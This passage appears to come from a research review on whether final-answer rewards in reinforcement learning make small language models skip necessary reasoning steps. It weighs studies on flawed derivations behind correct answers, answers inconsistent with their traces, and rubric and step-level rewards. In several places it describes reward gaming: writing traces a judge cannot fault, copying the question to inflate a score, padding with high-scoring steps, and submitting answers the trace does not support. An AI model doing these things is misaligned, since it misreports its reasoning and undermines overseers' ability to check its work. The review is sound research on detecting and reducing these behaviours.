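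Memorisation would predict a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak. If the difference comes from the 21 miracle steps and 110 other cases in the annotated sample, it is only about two standard errors. Sixty-four candidates is also a lot when many answers are small whole numbers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may simply be easy or their answers easy to guess. A comparison with problems that the model solved soundly would have helped, because many of those answers might also be among its top candidates.

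Whatever the cause, a final-answer reward could favor skipping steps on these problems, as on any that a model can answer without a derivation.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests the link between reasoning and answer more directly. It keeps the first 90% of the reasoning in a correct response and has the model rewrite the rest. If the reasoning had nearly settled the answer, the new ending should reach the same one. New endings did so less reliably for short responses, which suggests that the models had guessed some of those answers from inconclusive reasoning. The models had 30 billion parameters, so smaller ones may behave differently.

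### Standard and verified pass rates

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning in larger samples. They also report its verdicts on the 403 correct answers that the annotators had checked.

| | Gemini approved | Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found the reasoning sound | 210 | 41 |
| Annotators found a flaw | 8 | 144 |

Gemini, the judge, had an F1 score of 0.90 for identifying sound solutions and 0.85 for identifying flawed ones, based on the same counts. It accepted only 5% of the flawed solutions but rejected 16% of the sound ones. It judged the reasoning sound for 54% of the correct answers, compared with 62% for the annotators. Verified pass rates at one attempt are therefore likely to be somewhat too low.

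With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model produced at least one correct answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted on about 8 of the 30 problems, a Verified Pass@1024 of 26.7%. Its standard pass rate was 31.2 points higher, at about 58%, or 17 problems. On about 9 of those 17, the model reached the right answer at least once but never with a derivation that Gemini accepted. Yuan and colleagues report the same overall pattern for an 8-billion-parameter model.

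This gap is weak evidence about typical answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a Pass@1024 of 64%, higher than the model's. With so many attempts, luck alone could explain a correct answer. More attempts can also inflate the verified rate, because each extra flawed answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a problem has 20 correct answers with flawed reasoning and Gemini has a 5% chance of missing the flaw in each, it will approve at least one of them about two times in three. The annotators judged 62% of correct answers sound, and that figure is a better guide to how the model usually reasons.

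### Were the flaws there before training?

Yuan and colleagues scored the model trained with final-answer rewards and the one trained with the other reward, but not Qwen3-4B-Base before either kind of training. Their results therefore show that a model trained with final-answer rewards can reach many correct answers through flawed derivations, but not whether the training caused the flaws.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison for other models. It examined three models before they were given any reinforcement learning, including one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the traces and found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the responses with correct answers. Yuan and colleagues' 38% is within this range, though the problems and judges were different.

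They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a final-answer reward. Its accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, while the share of its correct answers with flawed derivations stayed at about 30%. At a constant share, doubling accuracy would double both the number of correct answers with sound derivations and the number with flawed ones.

Reasoning could have improved even though the share of correct answers with flawed solutions stayed flat. Ding and colleagues also found that flawed solutions were most common on problems a model rarely solved. As accuracy rises, more of the correct answers come from these hard problems, which should raise the flawed share. For the overall share to stay level, reasoning may have had to improve on the problems the model could already solve. Tracking individual problems would settle this, but Ding and colleagues report only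 the overall share.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 2,500 questions, many of them mathematical, and a judge compared the conclusion implied by each trace with the submitted answer. The two matched less often after training. In one response, the trace leads to −11 but the submitted answer is 10, which is correct and earns the full reward.

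| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers consistent with the trace | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Correct answers inconsistent with the trace | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The share of correct answers with inconsistent traces rose from 3% to 12%. The rise is about eight standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it, though a single training run might be unusual. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of that gain disappears if only answers with consistent traces count. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a final-answer reward can weaken the connection between reasoning and answer. The consistency test doesn't measure missing steps, and a trace with an invalid derivation can pass it, as the reflected point example shows.

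### The argument that answer rewards favor sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct final answers should improve reasoning, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. They divide traces into sound ones, which are accurate and complete, and all others. A sound trace leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and any other trace with probability $\beta$. GRPO reinforces whichever kind is right more often, so if $\alpha>\beta$, sound traces become more common.

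Wen and colleagues expect the effect to reinforce itself. As the model improves, its sound traces should reach the correct answer more often and its unsound traces should do so by luck less often, which widens the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

As with full and abridged solutions, the prediction reverses if $\alpha<\beta$, for example when a model recalls answers more reliably than it derives them. Wen and colleagues accept that something similar can occur when a model has learned false beliefs or biases that happen to give right answers.

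This is probably uncommon on hard problems, where many unsound traces miss the answer and keep $\beta$ low. But a low $\beta$ can hide one kind of unsound trace that succeeds more often than the group average, and training can reinforce that kind even when $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$.

In the invented example below, "shortcut" means a recalled answer or a lucky pattern. The average success rate is 54%. As in the earlier filtered-imitation example, each round makes the model reproduce the mix of traces among its correct answers.

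| Kind of trace | Success rate | Minus the average | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | +0.36 | 40% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Shortcut | 0.80 | +0.26 | 20% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Other unsound | 0.05 | −0.49 | 40% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Here $\alpha$ is 0.90 and $\beta$ is 0.30, so the assumption holds by a wide margin and sound traces become more common. But shortcuts also grow, from 20% of traces to about 30%, because they replace traces that usually failed. They then decline slowly, since they succeed almost as often as sound traces. Accuracy rises from 54% to 84% in the first round, while the sound share of correct answers rises only from 67% to 72%. In a model that learned this way, accuracy would rise quickly while the share of flawed solutions stayed nearly constant, much as in Ding and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

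The shortcuts might never disappear, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right.

### What Wen and colleagues found

Their main experiment compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model's Pass@K caught up with the trained model's as the number of attempts grew. Under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a judge to approve the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH and AMC, where the base model could already solve the problems with valid reasoning in a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

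One of the untrained model's answers shows why the two scores diverge. The problem is to count the rectangles whose sides all lie along sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. The model counts only 36 of the 66 available lines. It then counts all 630 pairs of those lines, whether or not they are parallel, and halves the total to get 315, which is correct even though the method does not count rectangles. Final-answer rewards did not cause this behavior, since the model had not been trained with them.

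Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and scored the traces along the way. The share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard training questions. This is a proper before-and-after comparison and it favors their argument, but progress was slow. After 400 steps, the model got most of the fully learned questions right nearly every time, yet the median share of approved traces on those questions was only about 70%. Because these groups had no wrong answers left, further training on the same questions could not correct the remaining traces.

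These figures are less certain because the judge can miss errors. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it accepted 92% of solutions in which they had planted a wrong number, so the true share of sound traces could be lower than 70%. Wen and colleagues also mention that the model may have learned to write traces in which the judge can't identify an error, which could explain some of the rise.

They also ran a test that relies less on the judge, using SFT to train fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies trained on later traces scored higher on AIME, and those trained on traces from the finished model nearly matched that model. Traces that the judge had rejected also became better training material over time. So the traces did improve in some way that helps a model reach right answers, but this doesn't show that they contain every necessary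 step.

All of this evidence comes from a model four times larger than the largest ones considered small here. Wen and colleagues compare mathematical reasoning at a smaller size only once, using two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is the same model after further training on final answers. The further-trained model did better on single attempts, but at large K neither score showed a clear gap between the two. Wen and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned, by imitating DeepSeek-R1, most of what a final-answer reward could teach it. If so, the result is weak evidence about a small model that starts without such training.

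### Two tasks with opposite results

A program can check the working on some problems without a judge. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) uses two such problems. In activity scheduling, the model has to find the largest number of activities that can be scheduled without overlapping. In the other, it has to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, that length is 3, as in 3, 4, 5. Both answers are small whole numbers that are easy to guess, so the researchers also checked the activities or numbers the model had selected to see whether it had found a real solution.

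After training on scheduling, the model produced the exact list of activities at least once in 256 attempts on about 64% of problems, compared with 14% for the base model. On the subsequence task, rewarding only the answer made the model drop its reasoning after a few updates and write little more than a number. It gave the correct length more consistently than the base model but was worse at finding the subsequence itself.

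The subsequence result would make sense if guessing a length succeeded about as often as deriving it, or more often. The researchers did not measure the two rates separately, so this explanation is untested. But the contrast shows that a final-answer reward can strengthen the working behind an answer on one task and remove it on another, even when both ask for a single small number.

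## Is the loss greater in small models than in large ones?

The evidence does not show that the loss is greater in small models. A direct test would give a small model and a large one the same final-answer training and count the necessary steps in their traces before and after. The available comparisons instead measure accuracy or the length or usefulness of the trace, and several change more than the size of the model. In *Step-GRPO*, one of the better-controlled comparisons, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the same mathematics problems.

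| Study | Models | Same training? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion | Yes | CIR and SR |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | Yes | Accuracy and length |
| Gan and colleagues | Several sizes within each of three families | Reinforcement learning throughout | Length |
| Chen and colleagues (graphs) | Llama with 8 and 70 billion | Same SFT examples, but GRPO only for the smaller model | Accuracy |
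| Ghosh and colleagues | 1.5, 4 and 7 billion, from three families | Same problems, different earlier training | Length and variety of responses |
| Mang and colleagues | 4 billion, and four leading models of 2025 | No | Flawed correct answers |

### Causal importance and sufficiency by size

The best support for a size effect comes from Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments. In their main model, which has 3 billion parameters, SR fell on 17 of 40 tasks. They trained three other models on the same tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low CIR and low SR on most tasks. Llama 3.2-3B also scored low, especially where its traces had shrunk to almost nothing. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR still ended near zero on some tasks, but SR generally rose and the traces became easier to check.

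The tasks may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues chose them to suit the 3-billion-parameter model, so they were harder for the smallest model and easier for the largest. Suppose the smallest model solves 2% of a task's questions. With 8 rollouts per question, 85% of its groups will contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal for GRPO. Its traces could stay poor because training barely changed them.

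A low score at the end is also different from a loss, since a model can't drop steps that it never wrote. One printed example does look like a loss. In the geometry task, a trace that began by explaining that the orthocenter is where a triangle's altitudes meet ended up as a single instruction to use the formula for the orthocenter. (The appendix attributes this trace to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably by mistake.)

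The smallest model also seems to have depended more on its reasoning. Its performance was correlated with CIR (0.59) and SR (0.45), while the correlations for the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.22 and 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. Perhaps the larger model could do well with or without useful working, and the smaller one mostly did well where it wrote some. (The reported p-values fit about 33 tasks for the smaller model and 28 for the larger, not 40, so the two sets of tasks may differ.)

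### Learning to write graphs at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues, whose results with an 8-billion-parameter model prompted the trade-off claim, also trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write reasoning graphs. The table gives the change in accuracy after SFT, in percentage points.

| Test set | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | −7.12 | +5.90 |
| AIW | −2.50 | +38.00 |
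| AR-LSAT | −2.28 | +0.44 |
| MedQA | +5.14 | +15.26 |
| MathQA | +5.64 | +29.08 |
| Average | −0.23 | +17.74 |

On the three general sets, writing graphs lowered the smaller model's scores and raised the larger one's, though the larger model got only one more question right on AR-LSAT. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model lacked the ability to reason in graphs.

The LogiQA results suggest that the two models would respond differently to a final-answer reward, which would support a size effect. The smaller model did better without a graph, so by the earlier reward-difference argument, GRPO should push it towards skipping the graph. The larger model was right 70% of the time with a graph and 64% without, so GRPO should push it towards writing one. On MedQA and MathQA, both models did better with graphs, so neither should learn to skip them.

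That remains a prediction, because only the 8-billion-parameter model received GRPO. The comparison is also imperfect because the untrained models had to answer without reasoning, so the larger model's 29-point gain on MathQA may come mostly from showing any working at all. AIW alone accounts for 43% of the larger model's average gain. The models also come from different Llama releases (3.1 and 3.3). Chen and colleagues give two learning rates for the larger model, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, but don't say which, if either, they used for SFT on the smaller one.

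### Length penalties at three sizes

If small models have less reasoning to spare, forcing them to be brief should hurt them more. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a length penalty that counts tokens, and compared it with their own step-aware method. Their method counts words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of thought, and favors correct responses that contain fewer of them than the group's average correct response. It also ends a rollout early once the model is confident of its answer. (These are not necessary steps. The full and abridged pencil solutions contain no such words, so each would count as one step.)

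Their results on AIME 2025 look like a size effect at first:

| Parameters | Untreated | GRPO, correctness only | Length penalty | Step-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| 8 billion | 60.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 73.3% |

With the length penalty, the smallest model scored half as much as with the step-aware method, and less than before training. The largest model scored 13.3 points less than with the step-aware method, but no less than before training. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the smallest model's drop to the fragile reasoning of small models.

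However, AIME has only 30 problems. The smallest model solved 6 with the length penalty and 12 with the step-aware method, and the largest solved 18 and 22, so the gaps differ by two problems. On AIME 2024, the smallest model did better with the length penalty, solving 16 problems against 13 with the step-aware method. Over both years, the step-aware method leads by 3 problems out of 60 at 1.7 billion parameters, 1 at 4 billion and 5 at 8 billion. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the three models scored 1.4, 2.0 and 1.8 points lower with the length penalty than with no training. I see no effect of model size in these figures.

 

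Plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, is closer to the training in question. Averaged over six test sets, it shortened the responses of the three models by 12%, 13% and 10%, from smallest to largest, so the smallest model lost about the same share of its text as the others. Average accuracy rose by 4.9 points in the smallest model, stayed level in the middle one and rose by 1.0 point in the largest. All three models are small, though, and their traces were thousands of tokens long before training, so much of the lost text may have been repetition.

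### Larger models can write less

Over a wider range of sizes, length points the other way. Gan and colleagues found that within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, larger models settled on shorter traces during reinforcement learning. They attribute this to overfitting, which their error bound represents with the coefficient $b$, larger in more capable models. Leaving out the logarithm, the best length minimises $a/L+b\sqrt{L}$, which gives

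$$L_{\text{best}}=\left(\frac{2a}{b}\right)^{2/3}$$

Doubling $b$ therefore shortens the best trace by 37%.

A simpler explanation is that a larger model can do more work between one written line and the next. It might go straight from the pencil problem to 6 with almost no risk of error, while a small model needs to write 36 and 30. The length measurements fit either explanation. If the simpler one is right, a final-answer reward could remove more necessary steps from large models' traces than from small models', because large models are more likely to get the answer right without writing those steps down. But a shorter trace may also just be less wordy, and Gan and colleagues did not count steps.

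### Flawed answers from leading models

Much more capable models also reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues found flaws in 38% of a 4-billion-parameter model's correct answers. They also gave 32 hard questions to four leading models of 2025.

| Model | Flawed correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
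| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These shares shouldn't be compared with the small model's 38%, because of how Mang and colleagues chose the questions. They sampled 32 responses to each question from the small model and kept a question only if at least one answer was correct and every correct answer rested on flawed reasoning. The small model's share on this set is therefore 100%, though it would probably fall if the model tried the same questions again.

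The rule also favors questions that the small model rarely gets right. If each correct answer had a 38% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, a question with one correct answer would qualify 38% of the time and a question with three only 5% of the time. The selected questions are hard, and flawed reasoning is known to be able to reach the right answer on them, so the leading models' shares are probably higher than on ordinary questions.

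The samples are also small. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 67% for o4-mini. The results show that correct answers with flawed reasoning are not unique to small models, but a fair comparison of rates would need questions chosen without reference to any model's answers.

### Why might size matter?

The best-supported reason why small models might end up with vaguer reasoning traces is that their traces are weaker before training. In Yu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, tasks that started with higher CIR and SR tended to end with higher scores. A smaller model that starts with vaguer traces should therefore end with vaguer ones, even if training removes no reasoning from them.

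Small models make more errors both in written steps, which favors writing fewer of them, and in unwritten leaps, which favors writing more. In the earlier invented example, with a 1% risk per written step and 36%/$n$ from the leaps, the best number of steps was 6. If a smaller model has a 2% risk per step and the same risk from leaps, the best number falls to about 4. If its risk from leaps also doubles, the best number is 6 again, and if that risk more than doubles, the smaller model should write more steps than the larger one. Gan and colleagues' lengths suggest that the leaps matter more, while the LogiQA scores of the 8-billion-parameter graph model suggest that long written solutions can be the greater danger.

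According to the limited-capacity argument, a small model has too few parameters to learn a new task and keep its old abilities. Ghosh and colleagues put forward a version of this argument in which a small model trained with GRPO should narrow its output to one high-scoring pattern and discard other behavior. The discarded behavior could include writing out steps that earn no reward.

The paper's own measurements don't fit well with the idea that smaller models lose more. On GSM8K, entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are, fell in all three models but stayed highest in the smallest, which also moved relatively little from its starting point. The smallest model also wrote the longest responses, at about 450 to 500 tokens against 150 to 180 for the other two. On science questions, entropy fell most sharply in the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model had already learned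 to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its earlier training may have mattered more than its size.

Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model is a more direct test of capacity. SFT on as few as 8 or 64 worked solutions raised its CIR and SR, and the gains mostly lasted or grew during later reinforcement learning. The model therefore had the capacity to write useful steps on those tasks, although training on final answers alone had not led it to do so.

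## Can training preserve the steps without losing accuracy?

In several experiments, small models trained to write fuller or sounder reasoning were at least as accurate as models trained on final answers alone, so the trade-off was avoidable on those tasks. But the experiments measured CIR, SR, judges' verdicts or length, and none counted necessary steps. A model could earn some of the rewards without writing more of the necessary steps.

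### Worked solutions before reinforcement learning

The simplest remedy is to keep the reward and change how the model writes before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues tried this on the eight puzzle tasks where their 3-billion-parameter model had ended with almost no usable reasoning. These included Sudoku, rotating a matrix and counting the 1s in a binary number. They had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They then used SFT to train the small model on the traces from 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, without the final answers, before running the usual GRPO with a final-answer reward.

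| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without worked solutions and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with larger numbers of them. Here the reasoning became more useful and the answers more accurate.

Two examples made a surprisingly large difference to SR. They can't have taught the model much about solving the puzzles, but they may have changed how it writes. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already samples. In the earlier two-style model, the pressure towards full solutions is $q(1-q)(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{skip}})$, where $q$ is the share of full solutions. If full solutions succeed 40 percentage points more often but make up only 1% of attempts, the pressure is about 0.004. If SFT raises their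 share to 50%, the pressure becomes 0.10, about 25 times as strong. This would explain why CIR and SR kept rising during GRPO once the model had seen a few examples.

The model may have become more accurate because it learned better methods, not because it wrote out more steps. A worked solution for rotating a matrix, for example, also teaches a method (swap rows and columns, then reverse each row). One way to check would be to run SFT on the same solutions with the intermediate grids deleted.

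This remedy needs little data, at most 512 solutions from the stronger model, and adds nothing to the reward that a model could exploit. But it does nothing to stop the model from dropping the steps later if leaving them out earns more reward.

Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter graph model lost steps during GRPO despite SFT on 9,869 examples, about 19 times as many as the largest set here. This may be because learning to write graphs had lowered the model's accuracy on LogiQA, so undoing what SFT had taught could increase its reward. On the eight puzzle tasks, by contrast, worked solutions raised accuracy. Other possible reasons are that the prompt asked for concise reasoning and that some links in the example graphs led nowhere, so part of what GRPO removed may have been dispensable. Nobody has separated these explanations, but the result shows that training on many examples doesn't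 guarantee that a model will keep the steps.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the traces without any worked solutions, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{out}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the final-answer reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten cuts in the trace instead of a cut at every token.

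This example scores the four rollouts of the pencil problem with $\alpha=1$. Rollout C would get an SR of 1 because a reader can finish "36 ÷ 5 =" without the question.

| Rollout | Final answer | SR | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B, abridged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, wrong, with working | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D, wrong, without working | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

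Training now favors the full solution over the abridged one, and it no longer stalls when every answer is right. A group of two full and two abridged solutions, all correct, would get totals of 2, 2, 1 and 1, and so advantages of +1 for the full solutions and −1 for the abridged ones. The final-answer reward alone would give all four an advantage of zero. The drawback is that B, which is correct, gets no more credit than C, which is wrong.

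In the experiments, adding a CIR or SR reward with a weight of 1 improved both measures, and final accuracy stayed level with training on answers alone. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other too. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also ended at about the same accuracy, although the model trained on answers alone improved faster at the start. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat runs with the SR reward.

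This is close to a direct test of the trade-off claim, because the pressure to write useful reasoning varied while the model and tasks stayed the same. More pressure neither lowered nor raised accuracy, and the extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks that the model could hardly solve at first.

A model could game the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, since the reader would then have everything it needs. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes any restatement of the question. Scores on the stricter version rose too, so copying can't explain all of the improvement.

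The printed traces show that neither reward worked in every case. On Sudoku, the model trained with the CIR reward copies out the puzzle and stops, and the model trained with the SR reward still writes that it will deduce the missing numbers but deduces none.

CIR has a different weakness. A lucky guess can score higher than a full solution, as the pencil example showed, so a CIR reward could favor guessing in the trace. In one printed trace that looks like guessing, the model has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It writes two lists of about 20 unexplained numbers, most of them three digits long, then answers 557.

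More concrete reasoning can also be wrong. The binary form of 102,202,527 contains seventeen 1s. When asked to count them, the CIR-trained model writes a binary string containing eight and reports sixteen.

The SR reward requires an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer twice for every rollout, so one pass over 20,000 questions with 4 rollouts each takes 160,000 calls per task. The CIR reward needs only the small model's own probabilities.

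### Marking schemes for each problem

A rubric reward scores the whole solution against a marking scheme. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point scheme for each training problem. Their prompt required each scheme to use criteria that a marker can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly, and to suit any valid method. The prompt's example scheme, for a proof that four points form a square, gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and checking the properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion.

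For the pencil problem, a made-up scheme might give 4 points for finding 36, 4 for finding 30 and 2 for the final division. The full solution would score 10 and the abridged one 2. Rollout C, which finds 36 and then goes wrong, would score 4, more than the abridged solution even though the abridged solution has the correct answer.

Calling Gemini for every rollout would be expensive, so the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do the marking. Gemini first marked a large set of sample solutions. (People checked 1,320 of its marks and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.) The small marker learned from these by SFT and then by PPO, with the reward

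$$R=1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

where $s_{\text{pred}}$ is its own mark and $s_{\text{target}}$ is Gemini's. A mark that is 3 points off earns 0.7. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO as before, but replaced the final-answer reward with the marker's score.

The model's answers became more accurate and its reasoning sounder. On all four sets of problems, it beat the model trained on final answers at every number of attempts, whether scored on answers alone or also on Gemini's check of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6% and the standard pass rate from about 58% to 84%, narrowing the gap from 31.2 points to 21.3.

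With 1,024 attempts, luck plays a large part in those figures. The human annotators' verdicts on ordinary samples are a better guide and show a smaller effect.

| | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |
| Share flawed | 38% | 33% |

The rubric-trained model gave 53 more correct answers with sound reasoning, while the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed about the same. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the drop could be due to chance. Nothing here suggests that better reasoning reduced accuracy.

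The kinds of flaw changed much more in a larger analysis:

| Flaw | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected Operational Preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified Assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome Irrelevance (harmless errors) | 67 | 118 |

The 71% fall in Miracle Steps is the most relevant result for completeness, because these are the flaws that clearly involve missing steps. But this analysis left out solutions that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct them. It therefore can't show whether the model learned to write flawed solutions that earn full marks.

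Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to more detailed working, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Their example is the reflected-point problem from earlier, where the model trained on final answers gets the right point by coincidence. The rubric-trained model derives the missing fact, that two rounds return the point to where it started, and uses it to reach the answer. It then writes (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its work. An annotator would count both solutions as flawed, although only the second contains the necessary step. This could explain how the number of flawed answers stayed level while the reasoning improved.

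The marker is a weak point because 17.6% of the correct answers it gave full marks had flawed reasoning. It also did not change during training, so a model could learn to produce the kinds of errors the marker misses. Responses also got longer. The researchers argue that the model was not padding to earn marks, because longer responses were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems tend to produce both long responses and mistakes, which could explain the correlation. A more direct test would be to add padding to finished solutions and see whether their marks rise.

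The method depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the schemes, supplied the marks for training and judged most of the results. Writing a scheme takes one call per problem, while scoring every step of ten solutions takes about 200 calls. The researchers did not test Gemini as a marker without schemes, so the gains may come as much from using a stronger model as from the schemes.

### Rubrics that change during training

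The audio study provides a sharper contrast, because there the model's reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing under a final-answer reward. Yu, Feng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with this reward:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}+\gamma\sum_k w_k b_k+\delta\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ combines the answer and format rewards. Each $b_k$ is 1 if the response does well on criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The last term discourages padding, where $\ell$ is the length of the trace in tokens and $L$ is a reference length. $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the two added terms.

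Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can process the sound directly, writes the first criteria for each question. During training it compares the model's eight responses, proposes new criteria and judges every response against them. The method then drops any criterion that all eight meet or all eight fail, because such a criterion has no effect on the advantages, just like a format reward that every rollout earns.

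With this reward, the length of the reasoning stabilized instead of collapsing. Accuracy was 78.0% on MMAU, compared with 75.2% for the final-answer reward, and 65.9% on MMSU, compared with 63.1%. The difference on MMSU, which has 5,000 questions, is about three standard errors. The collapse was therefore not necessary for higher accuracy on these tasks. It is unknown whether the longer traces contain every necessary step, because length does not measure completeness.

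This is probably the most expensive of these remedies. Gemini has to process each group of responses at every training step, so one pass through the 40,176 training questions would take at least that many calls. The length penalty limits one way of gaming the criteria, but the model could still learn to write whatever Gemini tends to approve.

### Scoring individual steps

Rewarding steps predates GRPO. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues concluded that feedback on final answers is an efficient way to get correct answers, while feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, helps when the reasoning must also be correct. They recommend final-answer feedback where a reliable and complete check exists. They also note that the steps may matter in themselves in education.

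Today the feedback usually comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. A simple approach is to combine a trace's step scores into one number and use it in place of the final-answer reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, using the product of its step scores as the reward. The scores rose quickly, but correctness barely changed. Wrong answers that scored highly tended to be longer and to overuse certain stock words.

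Their own method uses step scores only when every rollout in a group is wrong, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. This is common: before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward at all on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. In all other cases the method is ordinary GRPO. When it does use step scores, each step gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps:

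$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{n_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps in the group. In the invented example below, both rollouts of the pencil problem are wrong.

| Rollout | Step | Score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
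|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 12 = 36. | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.27 |
| C | 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2. | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.07 |
| D, padded | There are 3 boxes. | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.60 |
| D, padded | There are 5 children. | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.27 |
| D, padded | Each child gets 5. | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.07 |

The method separates the correct step in C from the mistake, which GRPO can't do. But it reinforces "There are 3 boxes" six times as strongly as the useful calculation, because more high-scoring steps follow it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums in a group shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This rules out some ways of gaming the scores, but it doesn't rule out padding a single rollout.

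The table gives average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every question | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Keeping the final answer as the main basis for reward seems to matter more than exactly how credit is assigned. The paper's headline gains, about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, match averages of relative increases. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one test set, AMC, whose scores are consistent with a test of only 83 questions.

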